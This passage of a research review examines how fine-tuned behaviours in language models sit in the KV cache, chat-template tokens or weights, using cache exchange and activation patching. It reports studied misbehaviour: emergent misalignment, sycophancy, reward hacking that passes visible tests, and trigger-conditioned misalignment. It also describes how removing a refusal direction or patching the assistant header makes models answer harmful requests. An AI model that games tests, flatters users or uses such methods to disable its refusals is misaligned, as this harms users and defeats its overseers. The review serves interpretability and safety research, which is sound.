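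Exchanging the cache also transferred dispositions, though often only when the exchange included the last prompt token. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none with its own cache, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's keys and values for the whole sequence. When the fine-tuned model used the original model's keys and values, its misalignment mostly disappeared. Sycophancy depended more on how much of the sequence the researchers exchanged, and both the prompt and answer tokens contributed to it.

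The fine-tuned skills depended mostly on which model's weights wrote the answer. With the fine-tuned model's cache, the original model could not produce the house-style JSON or the label trees, and it only partly succeeded at the phonetic transcriptions. The fine-tuned models kept most of their skill when they wrote with the original model's cache for the prompt. JSON extraction and semantic parsing got worse only when the original model also supplied the keys and values for the answer.

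Some of that last loss occurred because between 17% and 41% of the semantic parsing answers collapsed into loops of repeated labels or closing brackets. A model that writes a nested tree has to keep track of which brackets it has opened, and it gets this from the cache of its own answer. The original model had never learned the labels, so its keys and values for them were probably a poor record. Elsewhere the exchange did little damage to coherence. In the conventions and sycophancy, the judge's average coherence scores were between 97 and 99 out of 100 with or without the exchange.

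Loos and Eberle summarise the results by combining the two tests:

| | Relied upon | Not relied upon |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient** | German, refusal, lower case, misalignment, sycophancy, step-by-step reasoning (Qwen) | Step-by-step reasoning (Llama) |
| **Not sufficient** | Misalignment (Qwen, when the exchange leaves out the last prompt token) | JSON extraction, semantic parsing, Georgian and Hungarian transcription |

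Nearly everything falls in the top-left or bottom-right cell. In the bottom-left cell, the behaviour needs both the cache and the fine-tuned weights.

### Why capabilities stay behind

Loos and Eberle suggest that, for behaviours that move with the cache, fine-tuning acts like a steering vector written into the prompt, switching on something the original model can already do. That fits the conventions, since a plain instruction in the prompt is enough to make the original model answer in German or refuse, but not to make it write in a house style it has never seen.

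They also point to a theoretical result about learned prefixes, which are keys and values that a researcher trains and puts in front of the prompt. In a single attention head, the ratio between the weights on two tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{a_{ti}}{a_{tj}} = \exp\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i - q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

No other token's key appears in this expression, so a prefix can draw attention away from the whole message, but within that layer it can't change how much the head attends to one word of the message relative to another. A prefix may therefore bring out a skill the model already has but fail to teach one that needs new patterns of attention. Exchanging the cache is a stronger intervention because it also replaces the message's keys, though the queries of the answer tokens still come from the original model's weights.

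The result for capabilities applies only to caches produced by ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers have trained other caches that do carry capabilities, as a later section describes. The split in the results could also be between old and new abilities rather than between form and skill, because the original model could already follow all the conventions but lacked the two clearest capabilities.

Work on serving costs supports the finding that capabilities stay with the weights that write the answer. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B for school mathematics and for answering questions about a text. The fine-tuned models then wrote their answers using the original model's cache for every prompt token except the last. On 500 mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 49.8%. The original model alone scored 8.4%, so about nine tenths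 of the improvement from fine-tuning remained. With a second training seed, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. On questions about texts of 2,000 tokens, about three quarters of the improvement remained.

The original model's score in that comparison understates its ability because the model hit the 160-token limit on every mathematics problem. With the original model's cache, the fine-tuned model hit the limit in 30% of its answers instead of 15%. The extra length may come from a writing convention carried in the cache, while the arithmetic ability remains in the weights, although Rajput did not test this. *ICaRus*, a 2026 design, relies on a similar division. It freezes the part of the network that writes the cache and fine-tunes only the part that predicts answer tokens, so that several specialised models can share one cache.

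### Which tokens matter

The three levels of exchange are coarse, so Loos and Eberle also extended the exchanged part of the cache one token at a time. Here they fixed the text of the answer. The reading model wrote it, and the writing model then processed it with the reading model's keys and values for the first $k$ tokens and its own for the rest. At each later answer token, they compared the writing model's predictions with those of the unmodified original model and the unmodified fine-tuned model, and averaged the results into a score:

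$$s(k) = \frac{D_B(k)}{D_F(k) + D_B(k)}$$

$D_B$ is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions and $D_F$ is the divergence from the fine-tuned model's. A score of 0 means the predictions match the original model's, and 1 means they match the fine-tuned model's. If $D_B$ is 0.3 and $D_F$ is 0.1, the score is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

Divergences of 3 and 1 would also give 0.75, so the score can rise even when the exchange leaves the predictions far from those of both models. The score also measures probabilities along a fixed text, and a shift in probabilities doesn't always change what a model writes when it generates its own answer. Loos and Eberle found that the curves broadly agreed with the behaviour they had measured in freely generated answers.

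When the original Qwen2.5 uses the fine-tuned model's cache, the score changes in jumps. For German, lower case, step-by-step reasoning and the misalignment from financial and sports advice, it first rises within the system prompt, at some of the template tokens and at the words "Qwen," in the sentence that gives the model its name. The score hardly changes across the user's message, then jumps again in the assistant header, especially at the last prompt token. This last jump is moderate for most conventions and large for dispositions, which is why misalignment transfers so much better with the whole prompt than without its last token. The curves are mostly flat over the answer, except that sycophancy keeps rising and step-by-step reasoning falls.

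Qwen3.5 has no default system prompt, and almost the entire shift happens in the nine template tokens just before the answer. These tokens end the user's turn, open the assistant's turn and add an empty block where the model's reasoning would go. Just before them, the score for conventions and dispositions is only 0.02 to 0.17 in the original model. In the fine-tuned model, which starts from 1, it is still at least 0.98.

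These tokens are the same in every training example, so whatever fine-tuning stores there is available each time the model writes an answer. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with the prefix of misaligned models, covered in the next section, suggest the same explanation.

When the exchange happens by accident, a small part of the prompt can also have most of the effect. In *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied software that stores caches and looks them up by their text, without recording which fine-tuned model produced them. A model can then receive another model's cache without an error message. They trained one LoRA adapter to label film reviews normally and another to give the opposite label. When the inverted adapter wrote with the normal adapter's cache, the share of labels that followed its own policy dropped from 94% to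 64%.

In a follow-up, Song and colleagues varied how much of the prompt's cache came from the other adapter. Accuracy fell from 92% to 76% when they exchanged the first 33 tokens, and stayed near 76% when they exchanged 95, 158 or all 220. They didn't separate template tokens from the rest, so the result supports Loos and Eberle's finding that the effect is concentrated in a few places, but not their finding about which places. Even with the full exchange, most labels followed the adapter that wrote the answer, so the behaviour depends partly on the cache and partly on the weights.

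### Learning rate and full fine-tuning

Loos and Eberle ran their main experiments with LoRA at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, and it turned out to matter a great deal for whether a model relies on its cache. They retrained the German version of Qwen2.5 at other learning rates, and also with full fine-tuning. The table gives the share of answers that were still in German when the fine-tuned model wrote with the original model's cache for all prompt tokens but the last:

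| Learning rate | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0% | 0% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0% | 60–62% |
| $3 \cdot 10^{-5}$ | not given | 97% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 64% | not given |
| $2 \cdot 10^{-4}$ | 86% | not given |

After gentle training, the behaviour depends entirely on the cache. After stronger training, the fine-tuned weights can also produce it from the original model's cache. The LoRA models' cache remained sufficient throughout this range, as the original model answered in German 78–97% of the time when using it. Refusal followed the same pattern, and at $10^{-4}$ the fine-tuned model still refused in every answer when using the original model's cache. The other two models also showed the effect for German. Strongly trained conventions therefore belong in the top right cell of the table of results, where the cache and the weights are each sufficient.

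Full fine-tuning gives nearly the same curve as LoRA when its learning rates are multiplied by 7.7, a factor that Loos and Eberle fitted to these runs. They also trained only the matrices that LoRA modifies, but without its restriction to low rank. The results matched full fine-tuning, so the shift comes from the unrestricted updates, not from training additional parts of the network such as the embeddings. Within LoRA, rank made no difference to reliance at the default learning rate. At $5 \cdot 10^{-5}$, though, the share of German answers that survived rose from 10–17% at ranks of 8 or below to 65% at rank 512.

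With the strongest full fine-tuning, at a learning rate of $3 \cdot 10^{-5}$, the cache was no longer sufficient. The fine-tuned model still answered in German almost always, but the original model did so in only 21% of its answers when using the fine-tuned model's cache. The same convention can thus be stored in the cache, mostly in the decoding weights, or in both, depending on how strongly the model was trained. Capabilities were less sensitive to training strength. Even at a LoRA learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the original model got no JSON record or label tree right with the fine-tuned model's cache.

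### How strong the evidence is for misalignment

The evidence is weaker for misalignment than for German. The transferred rate of 4.8% is a large proportion of 7.2%, but both rates are small. They are far below the 20% that Betley and colleagues measured in GPT-4o and the roughly 50% in GPT-4.1, though those measurements used a selected set of questions and a different scoring method. A model that gives harmful answers half the time might have learned them in a different way, particularly if its training was stronger.

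Results from full fine-tuning add to the doubt. Loos and Eberle fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which for German has about the same effect as LoRA at $8 \cdot 10^{-5}$. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 5–8% of the time. When the original models wrote with the fine-tuned models' caches of the prompt, at most 1% of answers were misaligned. When the fine-tuned models wrote with the original models' caches, at most 2% were. Neither the fine-tuned cache nor the fine-tuned decoding weights produced much misalignment alone, so these models apparently needed both.

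The same training affected sycophancy differently. With the original models' caches for the prompt, the fully fine-tuned models endorsed false claims 45–80% of the time, compared with 9–24% for the LoRA models. Misalignment and sycophancy are both dispositions, but stronger training made only sycophancy clearly independent of the cache. In LoRA models, higher learning rates also tended to preserve more of the misalignment when the caches were exchanged, though the confidence intervals were wide.

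With both kinds of training, using the original model's cache removes most of the misalignment. This is useful for suppressing the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the harmful answer is fixed before the model starts to write, because the fine-tuned model's cache would then have to be enough on its own to produce that answer.

### Exchanges in larger models

None of the models in these experiments has more than eight billion parameters. Song and colleagues tested a range of sizes with their film reviews. They merged the two opposite labelling policies into full copies of Qwen2.5, so that each copy looked like a new version of the same model, and had one version write with the other's cache. They used 300 reviews at each size:

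| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy with its own cache | Accuracy with the other version's cache |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 89.3% | 75.0% |
| 7B | 94.7% | 90.0% |
| 14B | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| 32B | 95.7% | 94.3% |

The loss shrank from 14.3 points to 1.4, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Larger models relied less on the cache here, but this is a single task. The same training settings can also have a stronger or weaker effect on a larger model, and the learning-rate results suggest that this could matter as much as size.

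Conventions can still transfer through the cache in much larger models. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026) tested the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its pretrained version, Flash-Base. The models received a long list of records and an instruction to return only the value for a given key. Flash-Base tended to restate the question instead, and so scored 0%. When it received Flash's cache for the records and the instruction, and processed only the question, it scored 91% on prompts of 2,000 tokens with its weights unchanged. Flash had learned to follow such instructions in broad post-training, so this kind of transfer isn't limited to narrow fine-tuning or to LoRA.

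Another pair in the same study gave the opposite result, with the convention staying with the writing model. Qwen3-30B-A3B reasons before it answers, so it scored 0% under the study's limit of eight answer tokens. The later Instruct-2507 version answers directly. It still did so when given the older model's cache, and got up to 80% of the values right, possibly because it processed the question and everything after it itself. If the habit of reasoning first depends on the last few template tokens, as the sweep in Qwen3.5 would suggest, the older model's cache never included that habit.

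These studies also show why we need to look at whole answers. On questions about long documents, Tao and colleagues found that giving a newer version of Flash the older version's cache left the first token unchanged 87.5% of the time, but 46.2% of all answers changed later on. For example, when asked which of two bands was still together, the newer version wrote "Switchfoot" with its own cache and "Switchfoot is still together." with the older one. In *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 76.2% when it wrote with the cache of its pretrained version, even though the first tokens of its answers were identical.

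Tao and colleagues traced how an exchanged cache affects an answer through the network. When they replaced only layer 37's cache in the newer Flash model with the older version's, the layer's attention output barely changed, with a relative error of 0.019. When they kept the layer's own cache but gave it the input produced by an exchange in the earlier layers, the error was 0.473. The small effects of each layer's cache accumulate in the vector of the token being processed. Restoring the original cache in the last seven layers therefore repaired only one of four answers that the exchange had changed from right to wrong.

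### Exchanging caches between two personas

A cache exchange also works within one model if the two runs have different system prompts. Sun, Lu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression* (September 2026). One system prompt described Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency-room veteran, and the other described Priya, an anxious and apologetic graduate of a coding course. The user asked why a sourdough starter had died. While the model answered as the nurse, the researchers overwrote its cache at every step with the cache from a separate run as Priya, either in all layers or in a band of them. They generated ten 50-token answers per condition.

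They used the model's activations at layer 28 to measure how far it had moved towards Priya. Positive scores mean the activations are closer to Priya's than to the nurse's. They also counted phrases typical of Priya, such as "oh no" and "I'm so sorry". To detect repetition, they divided the number of different words in an answer by its total number of words.

| Layers exchanged | Score at layer 28 | Priya's phrases per 100 words | Share of different words |
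|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | −1.38 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 9–20 | +3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | +4.09 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All | +3.96 | 24.8 | 0.65 |

The internal scores in the last three rows are almost the same, but the generated text is very different. Only exchanging the middle layers gave answers that sounded like Priya and did not repeat themselves heavily. Exchanging all layers produced strings such as "three months, three months, three months". A close match in activations didn't guarantee a close match in behaviour. The same caution applies to Loos and Eberle's proximity score, so the rates they measured in free answers are better evidence than their curves.

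Counting phrases is a crude way to recognise a persona, especially one who often says "um" and "sorry", because a broken answer can score highly. The exchange also brought in more than the persona, because the cache from Priya's run included a record of text that the nurse's run had never written. Sun and colleagues controlled for this by running both system prompts over the same answer tokens, much as Loos and Eberle did when they exchanged the whole sequence. With the middle layers exchanged, the internal score was nearly unchanged at +3.60, and Priya's phrases appeared 10.7 times per 100 words. With all layers exchanged, the internal score was still +2.83, but the phrases fell from 24.8 to 3.3 per 100 words. Much of the apparent transfer in that condition may therefore have come from the imported text, although the control also made the answers generally less fluent.

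## Altering and patching the chat-template tokens

Swapping a whole prompt's cache changes many tokens at once. In Loos and Eberle's token-by-token sweep, a few template tokens produced much of the effect. These tokens are easy to test separately because they are the same for every question. Researchers can alter the tokens, or keep the text unchanged and replace the fine-tuned model's activations at those tokens with the original model's.

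### Refusals and the assistant header

Research on refusals pointed to the template first. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For every layer $\ell$ and every token $i$ of the assistant header, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones:

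$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmful}} h_i^{(\ell)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmless}} h_i^{(\ell)}(x)$$

From these candidates, they kept the direction that best controlled refusals on other instructions and disturbed the model least. Removing it from the activations made the models comply with harmful requests they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

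This does not show that refusal is determined at the header. Arditi and colleagues looked for the direction only at header tokens, but they removed or added it at every token of the prompt and the answer. The best token for measuring it also varies between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B and the fifth token from the end for Llama-3.1-8B, which in the standard template is the marker that closes the user's message.

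Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, intervened at the header. They studied only the template tokens after the message, since those before it cannot contain any information about the request. In six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, they first measured how much attention the last prompt token paid to the message and to the header. When the request was harmful, some attention heads moved a large part of their attention from the message to the header.

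They then paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length and copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful one, either at the message tokens or at the header tokens. They measured the effect as the change in the probability that the model complies:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{comply} \mid \text{harmful request, patched}) - P(\text{comply} \mid \text{harmful request})$$

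Patching the header raised this probability more than patching the message did. Intervening on the header alone was also enough to make the models answer harmful requests.

Because the comparison is between two requests to one model, it shows where a chat model's refusal is easiest to change, but not which computations safety training altered. The header may just be where the model sums up what it found in the message. A 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), supports this. It found a direction for harmfulness at the message and a separate one for refusal at the header. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but no longer refused it. Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found different directions for them,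 though steering along any of them had much the same effect.

The prefix affects refusals too. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of several models so that they could no longer represent the refusal direction. The edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without its default system prompt, but 22.6% with it. For Qwen 7B, the rates were 74.8% without its prompt and 79.2% with it. Llama-2's prompt contains safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but the researchers' further analysis suggested that this difference doesn't fully explain the gap.

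Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-Tuning*, found a related effect with ordinary fine-tuning on data such as mathematics problems and medical conversations. How much of its safety a model kept depended on the templates used in training and afterwards. The model kept more when the prompt in use differed from the training prompt, which suggests that some of the damage from fine-tuning depended on the training prompt. Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards.

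### The Piggyback Hypothesis

In *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, Zhao and colleagues applied this idea to emergent misalignment. They propose that a narrowly trained behaviour spreads because it attaches to the tokens that all prompts share. A dataset of bad financial advice contains thousands of different questions, but the template around them is always the same. If the model ties the bad advice to the template, it will also give bad advice to a bored user who never mentioned money.

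The gradient formula from the first section shows why this is plausible. At any given point in training, the prefix's activations are the same in every example. For a prefix token $i$ and a batch of $N$ examples, the contribution to the gradient of a head's key matrix is therefore

$$\left( \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_n}{\partial k_i} \right) h_i^{\top}$$

All $N$ examples adjust the key and value that the model computes from the same vector $h_i$. If all the examples train the model towards bad advice, their contributions add up, while changes specific to one question tend to cancel. Tokens in the message have different activations in each example, so changes there add up only to the extent that the messages are similar.

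But the messages in a narrow dataset resemble each other, so the gradient alone doesn't determine whether the model ties the behaviour to the template or to the topic.

The simplest test is to change the text. Zhao and colleagues did this with a misaligned Qwen2.5-7B that had an average alignment score of 39.7 out of 100. Altering tokens in the prefix raised the score to 73.2, but altering tokens in the user's query did not raise it. If the score had risen only because unfamiliar text disrupts any fine-tuned behaviour, altering the query should have raised it too.

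Altering the prefix has two drawbacks as a test. It changes the prompt's content, and Qwen2.5's default system prompt describes the model as a helpful assistant. The new tokens also pass through the fine-tuned weights, so their keys and values still differ from the original model's, which may bring back some of the bad behaviour.

Patching the cache avoids both problems. The original model processes the prefix and stores its keys and values in the cache. The fine-tuned model then processes the message and the assistant header, and writes the answer. The text stays the same. Patching raised the alignment score of a Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on bad financial advice from 40.8 to 90.4.

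The fine-tuned model therefore relied on its own cache for the prefix, which is the same for every question. This is strong evidence that most of this model's misalignment depends on a change that fine-tuning made to how it reads the prompt.

The patch covers only the prefix, but it also changes the activations of the message and header tokens, because they attend to the original model's keys and values there. The result therefore measures the prefix's total effect, and we can't tell from it whether the answer tokens attend to the prefix directly or get its influence through the header. The patch also tests only whether the model relies on the prefix, not whether the prefix is sufficient by itself. The closest evidence on sufficiency is Loos and Eberle's sweep in Qwen2.5, where the prefix alone moved the predictions only part of the way.

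### Patching one layer at a time

Researchers can also patch a single layer, rather than exchanging keys and values in all layers, to see where in the network the change matters. They replace the fine-tuned model's activations for the chosen tokens at that layer with the original model's activations on the same input. The later layers then process the patched activations with the fine-tuned weights.

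In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this method on Qwen3-4B models they had trained to cheat on coding tests. Patching layers 0 to 8 or layers 20 to 35 did not reduce the cheating, but patching roughly layers 11 to 19 did. In a model trained with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", patching the assistant header at layer 16 lowered the cheating rate from 72% to 46%.

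A peak in the middle layers is partly a result of the method. After a patch at an early layer, the fine-tuned weights in the layers above can make the same change again. A patch at a late layer leaves the altered keys and values in the layers below, where later tokens can still read them. A single patch therefore has its greatest effect where the model has already made most of the change but later tokens have yet to read it. A single-layer patch also removes less than a full exchange of the cache, so a drop from 72% to 46% doesn't mean that the header accounts for only a third of the behaviour.

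### Where the prefix matters less

In some models, the misalignment depends on the assistant header rather than the prefix. Zhao and colleagues found this in Qwen3-8B, whose default prefix is only a few tokens long. Loos and Eberle saw the same pattern in Qwen3.5-4B, which also has no default system prompt.

Misalignment also arises when the training examples have no prefix, so narrow training can have broad effects without one. A model may still come to depend on a prefix if it is there. One explanation is that the behaviour attaches to the header when the prefix is missing. That would fit the general form of the hypothesis, in which the behaviour can attach to any tokens the training examples share.

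The general form of the hypothesis is harder to test, however, because it allows the behaviour to attach to the prefix, the header or both. A failed patch at one of them is therefore only weak evidence against it. Stronger evidence would be a model that remains misaligned when the original model supplies the cache for all the template tokens and the fine-tuned model processes only the message and the answer. The hypothesis must also account for features that messages share without sharing any tokens, such as being a request for advice. Fine-tuning could tie the bad behaviour to those features as well, and patching the template would then remove only part of it.

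### The Persona Hierarchy Model

In October 2026, members of the same group published a theory of when a behaviour learned under one system prompt appears under others. Chat models have a default persona, the helpful assistant they present unless instructed otherwise. Zhao and colleagues propose that this persona influences the model's behaviour under every prompt, and that a system prompt such as "You are a cyborg" adds a local persona on top. In their theory, if the training prompt evokes something close to the default persona, fine-tuning changes the default persona and the behaviour spreads to other prompts. If it evokes a distant persona, fine-tuning changes mostly the local persona and the behaviour stays with that prompt.

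In the small experiment that motivated the idea, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. It went from accepting none to accepting all of them. With a system prompt to refuse such requests, the trained model still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none. With a prompt to accept everything, the original model accepted only 76.1%. The default behaviour partly persists despite explicit instructions against it.

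For the main test, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours under 15 system prompts each, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were:

- **Mentioning goblins.** The idea came from OpenAI, which had rewarded creature metaphors under a nerdy persona and found that its chatbot then mentioned goblins elsewhere.
- **Short reasoning** on mathematics problems.
- **Sycophancy.** In training, the user proposed a correct greatest common divisor and the model praised it. In the test, the user's answer was wrong.
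- **Reward hacking.** The model wrote code that passed the tests in the prompt and failed others. For a task about palindromes, one training answer simply listed the test inputs with their expected results.

They define *narrowness* as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. If $B(s)$ is the rate under prompt $s$, and $S$ is the set of other prompts, then

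$$\Delta = B(s_{\text{train}}) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} B(s)$$

A Qwen3-4B model trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. Its narrowness, the difference between the two rates, was 16.6 points. With three other training prompts, the rates averaged 63.8% and 0.4%, a narrowness of about 63 points.

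Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far a prompt is from the default persona. They put the prompt in front of 10,000 web texts and averaged the model's activations at the last input token. They did the same with the default prefix, then took the cosine distance between the two averages over a range of middle layers.

Prompts that were further from the default persona led to narrower behaviours. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. Rank correlations, which depend less on extreme cases, were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47. The correlation also varied between behaviours, so the researchers recommend using the distance only to predict which of several training prompts will give a narrower result. The distance doesn't predict how far a behaviour will spread.

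Two further experiments changed the distance deliberately. In one, the researchers trained a model under the default prefix and then again under another prompt. When both stages were about goblins, the narrowness after the second stage fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. When the second stage was about sycophancy instead, it fell from 20.7 to 7.4.

In the other experiment, they trained a model to respond to web texts under one prompt as it did under the default prefix, then trained the target behaviour under that prompt. For a prompt about a playful mentor, the first step reduced the distance to the default persona from 0.0221 to 0.0014. The narrowness of reward hacking then fell from 18.5 points to about zero and that of sycophancy from 26.0 to 5.6, but that of goblins fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. Something other than this distance must tie the goblin behaviour to its training prompt. The researchers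 may have measured persona at the wrong place for this behaviour, or the model may respond to the literal words of the prompt, whatever persona they evoke.

### Narrow behaviours at the prefix, broad ones at the header

Zhao and colleagues then patched models that mentioned goblins and models that cheated on tests. For each model, they kept the training prompt and replaced the middle-layer activations at either the prefix or the assistant header with the original model's.

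In models that mentioned goblins only under the training prompt, patching the prefix greatly reduced the mentions, and patching the header did little. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, which mentioned goblins under many prompts, patching the header greatly reduced the mentions, and patching the prefix did little. For reward hacking, patching the header had the larger effect in most models. For both behaviours, patching the prefix removed more of the behaviour in models where it was narrower, and patching the header removed less.

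This makes sense because the prefix includes the system prompt, so its activations differ from one system prompt to the next, and a change tied to those activations may not appear under a different one. The header's tokens are always the same, so although they attend to the prefix, a change in how the model processes them can affect the answer under any system prompt.

The effects of the two patches overlap, though, because by the middle layers the header's activations already contain information from the prefix. Replacing them with the original model's activations also removes that information. Some of the apparent dependence on the header may therefore be an effect of the prefix that passes through the header. The opposite error, attributing the header's effect to the prefix, is smaller because the header cannot influence the prefix's activations.

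The same study contains a result about emergent misalignment that complicates this picture. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations with risky financial advice, each with a fixed sentence as the system prompt. They wanted the sentence to act as a trigger, so that the model would misbehave only when it was present. They then asked general questions outside finance, with the trigger and with five other prompts:

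| Trigger in training | Misaligned answers with the trigger | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A random deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% |
| "You are a homunculus…" | 67.0% | 27.7% |
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, most of the misalignment also appeared without the trigger. It was most limited to prompts with the trigger when that trigger was the homunculus, the only one that describes a persona, as the theory would predict. A training penalty called persona-preserving regularization, covered in a later section, made the misalignment much more specific to the trigger in all four cases.

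### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The two studies seem to disagree about which tokens broad behaviours depend on. In the Piggyback experiments, one such behaviour depended on the prefix, but according to the Persona Hierarchy Model, they depend on the header.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "broad". Emergent misalignment is broad across topics, in that a model trained on finance gives bad advice about boredom. Zhao and colleagues' measure of narrowness concerns system prompts, and a behaviour can be broad in topic and still depend on one prompt. The misaligned Qwen2.5-7B gave bad answers on unrelated topics, but its alignment score rose sharply when the prefix changed, so some of its misalignment was narrow by the later study's definition.

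The choice of models probably matters as well. The later study patched Qwen3-4B, which has no default system prompt. In the earlier study, Qwen3-8B was the exception that depended on the header. If a chat model is trained without a system prompt, the assistant's behaviour has to be attached to the remaining template tokens, and later fine-tuning might change the model most easily at those tokens. This would also explain why the helpful-assistant version of Qwen3-4B depended on the header even though it had a system prompt that the researchers could patch.

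The methods also differ. Replacing the prefix's cache in every layer is a stronger intervention than replacing its activations in one layer, so a prefix that seems unimportant in a single-layer patch might matter when the cache is replaced in every layer.

None of this fully explains the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Its misalignment almost disappeared when the original model supplied the prefix's cache, which suggests that the misalignment depends on the prefix. Yet in the trigger experiments, the same model, fine-tuned on similar data, stayed misaligned under most changes of system prompt. Both results could hold if the misalignment depends on the prefix but not on what the system prompt says. A new system prompt still passes through the fine-tuned weights, which may change its keys and values in much the same way as they changed the old prompt's. The Llama template also puts a few fixed tokens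 and a date header before any custom instruction, and the misalignment could depend on those.

If this is correct, a behaviour's persistence under new prompts doesn't show that it has moved to the header. The Llama models with triggers would be a good test. The Persona Hierarchy Model predicts that the model trained with a session number depends mostly on the header, and that the model trained with the homunculus depends more on the prefix. The published patching experiments covered only goblins and reward hacking.

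### Patching a model whose misalignment returned

The experiments so far patched the prompt. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) also patched the answer's tokens, in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had become misaligned in an unusual way.

They aimed to prevent emergent misalignment during training. They used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of 32 to find 20 features that could both cause and suppress misaligned answers. While they fine-tuned the model on incorrect financial advice, they penalised it whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning led to misaligned answers 40% of the time. A moderate penalty reduced the rate to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, though 12% of the answers then became incoherent.

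These figures are for one pass through the data. With longer training, the misalignment gradually returned, even though the penalised features stayed suppressed. After two passes with a moderately strong penalty, about 32% of answers were misaligned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used patching to find out how this model became misaligned despite the penalty.

First, they patched the prompt by replacing the activations of all its tokens, from the system prompt to the header, with the original model's at one layer. They then let the fine-tuned model write its answer with no further changes, and repeated this for each layer in turn. Patching layers below 20 reduced the misalignment more than patching layer 20 or above. None of the answers became incoherent, and the model didn't start to refuse. The researchers call this "weak but consistent evidence" that the lower layers set up the misaligned behaviour.

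The caution is justified, because part of the pattern again results from the method. A patch at layer 30 leaves nearly all of the altered cache in place, so it could hardly have had a large effect, regardless of where the misalignment came from. The reductions at lower layers are more informative, because they show that the misaligned answers depended partly on how the model had processed the prompt.

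In the other experiment, the researchers patched only the answer tokens. Each time the fine-tuned model processed one of its own answer tokens, they replaced the layer-20 activation with the original model's activation for the same token. Layers 21 to 32 then ran with the fine-tuned weights and produced the next token. Misaligned answers fell from about 32% to 0%. No answers were incoherent, and 2% were refusals.

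At first sight, this seems to place the cause in decoding, because the intervention touched only answer tokens and removed all of the misalignment. But it matters how the researchers got the replacement activation. They ran the original model on the full text, meaning the prompt and the answer so far. Write $F^{20}$ for the computation in the first 20 layers, $y$ for the current answer token and $C$ for the keys and values of everything before it in those layers. The patch replaces

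$$F^{20}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(y,\, C_{\text{fine-tuned}}) \quad\text{with}\quad F^{20}_{\text{original}}(y,\, C_{\text{original}})$$

Fine-tuning changes both the weights that process the answer token and the cache that those weights read from. In the fine-tuned model, the lower layers attend to the cache that the fine-tuned weights computed from the prompt, and they carry information from it into the activation at layer 20. The original model's activation contains no information from that cache.

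The patching result can't show whether the misalignment came from the prompt's keys and values or from how the fine-tuned weights process answer tokens, because the rate would be near 0% in either case. If the misalignment came entirely from the prompt's keys and values, the patch would remove it because the replacement activation comes from a run with a normal prompt. The patch would also remove misalignment that came entirely from how the fine-tuned weights process answer tokens.

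Separating the effects of the weights and the cache would require changing one at a time. Replacing the activation with $F^{20}_{\text{original}}(y, C_{\text{fine-tuned}})$, which applies the original weights to the fine-tuned model's cached prompt, would test whether the altered prompt cache is enough. Replacing it with $F^{20}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(y, C_{\text{original}})$ would test whether the new weights are enough. For a clean result, either test would have to treat the prompt's part of the cache separately from the part for earlier answer tokens. Loos and Eberle's cache exchange makes this kind of separation, but for the whole network and in models without the penalty.

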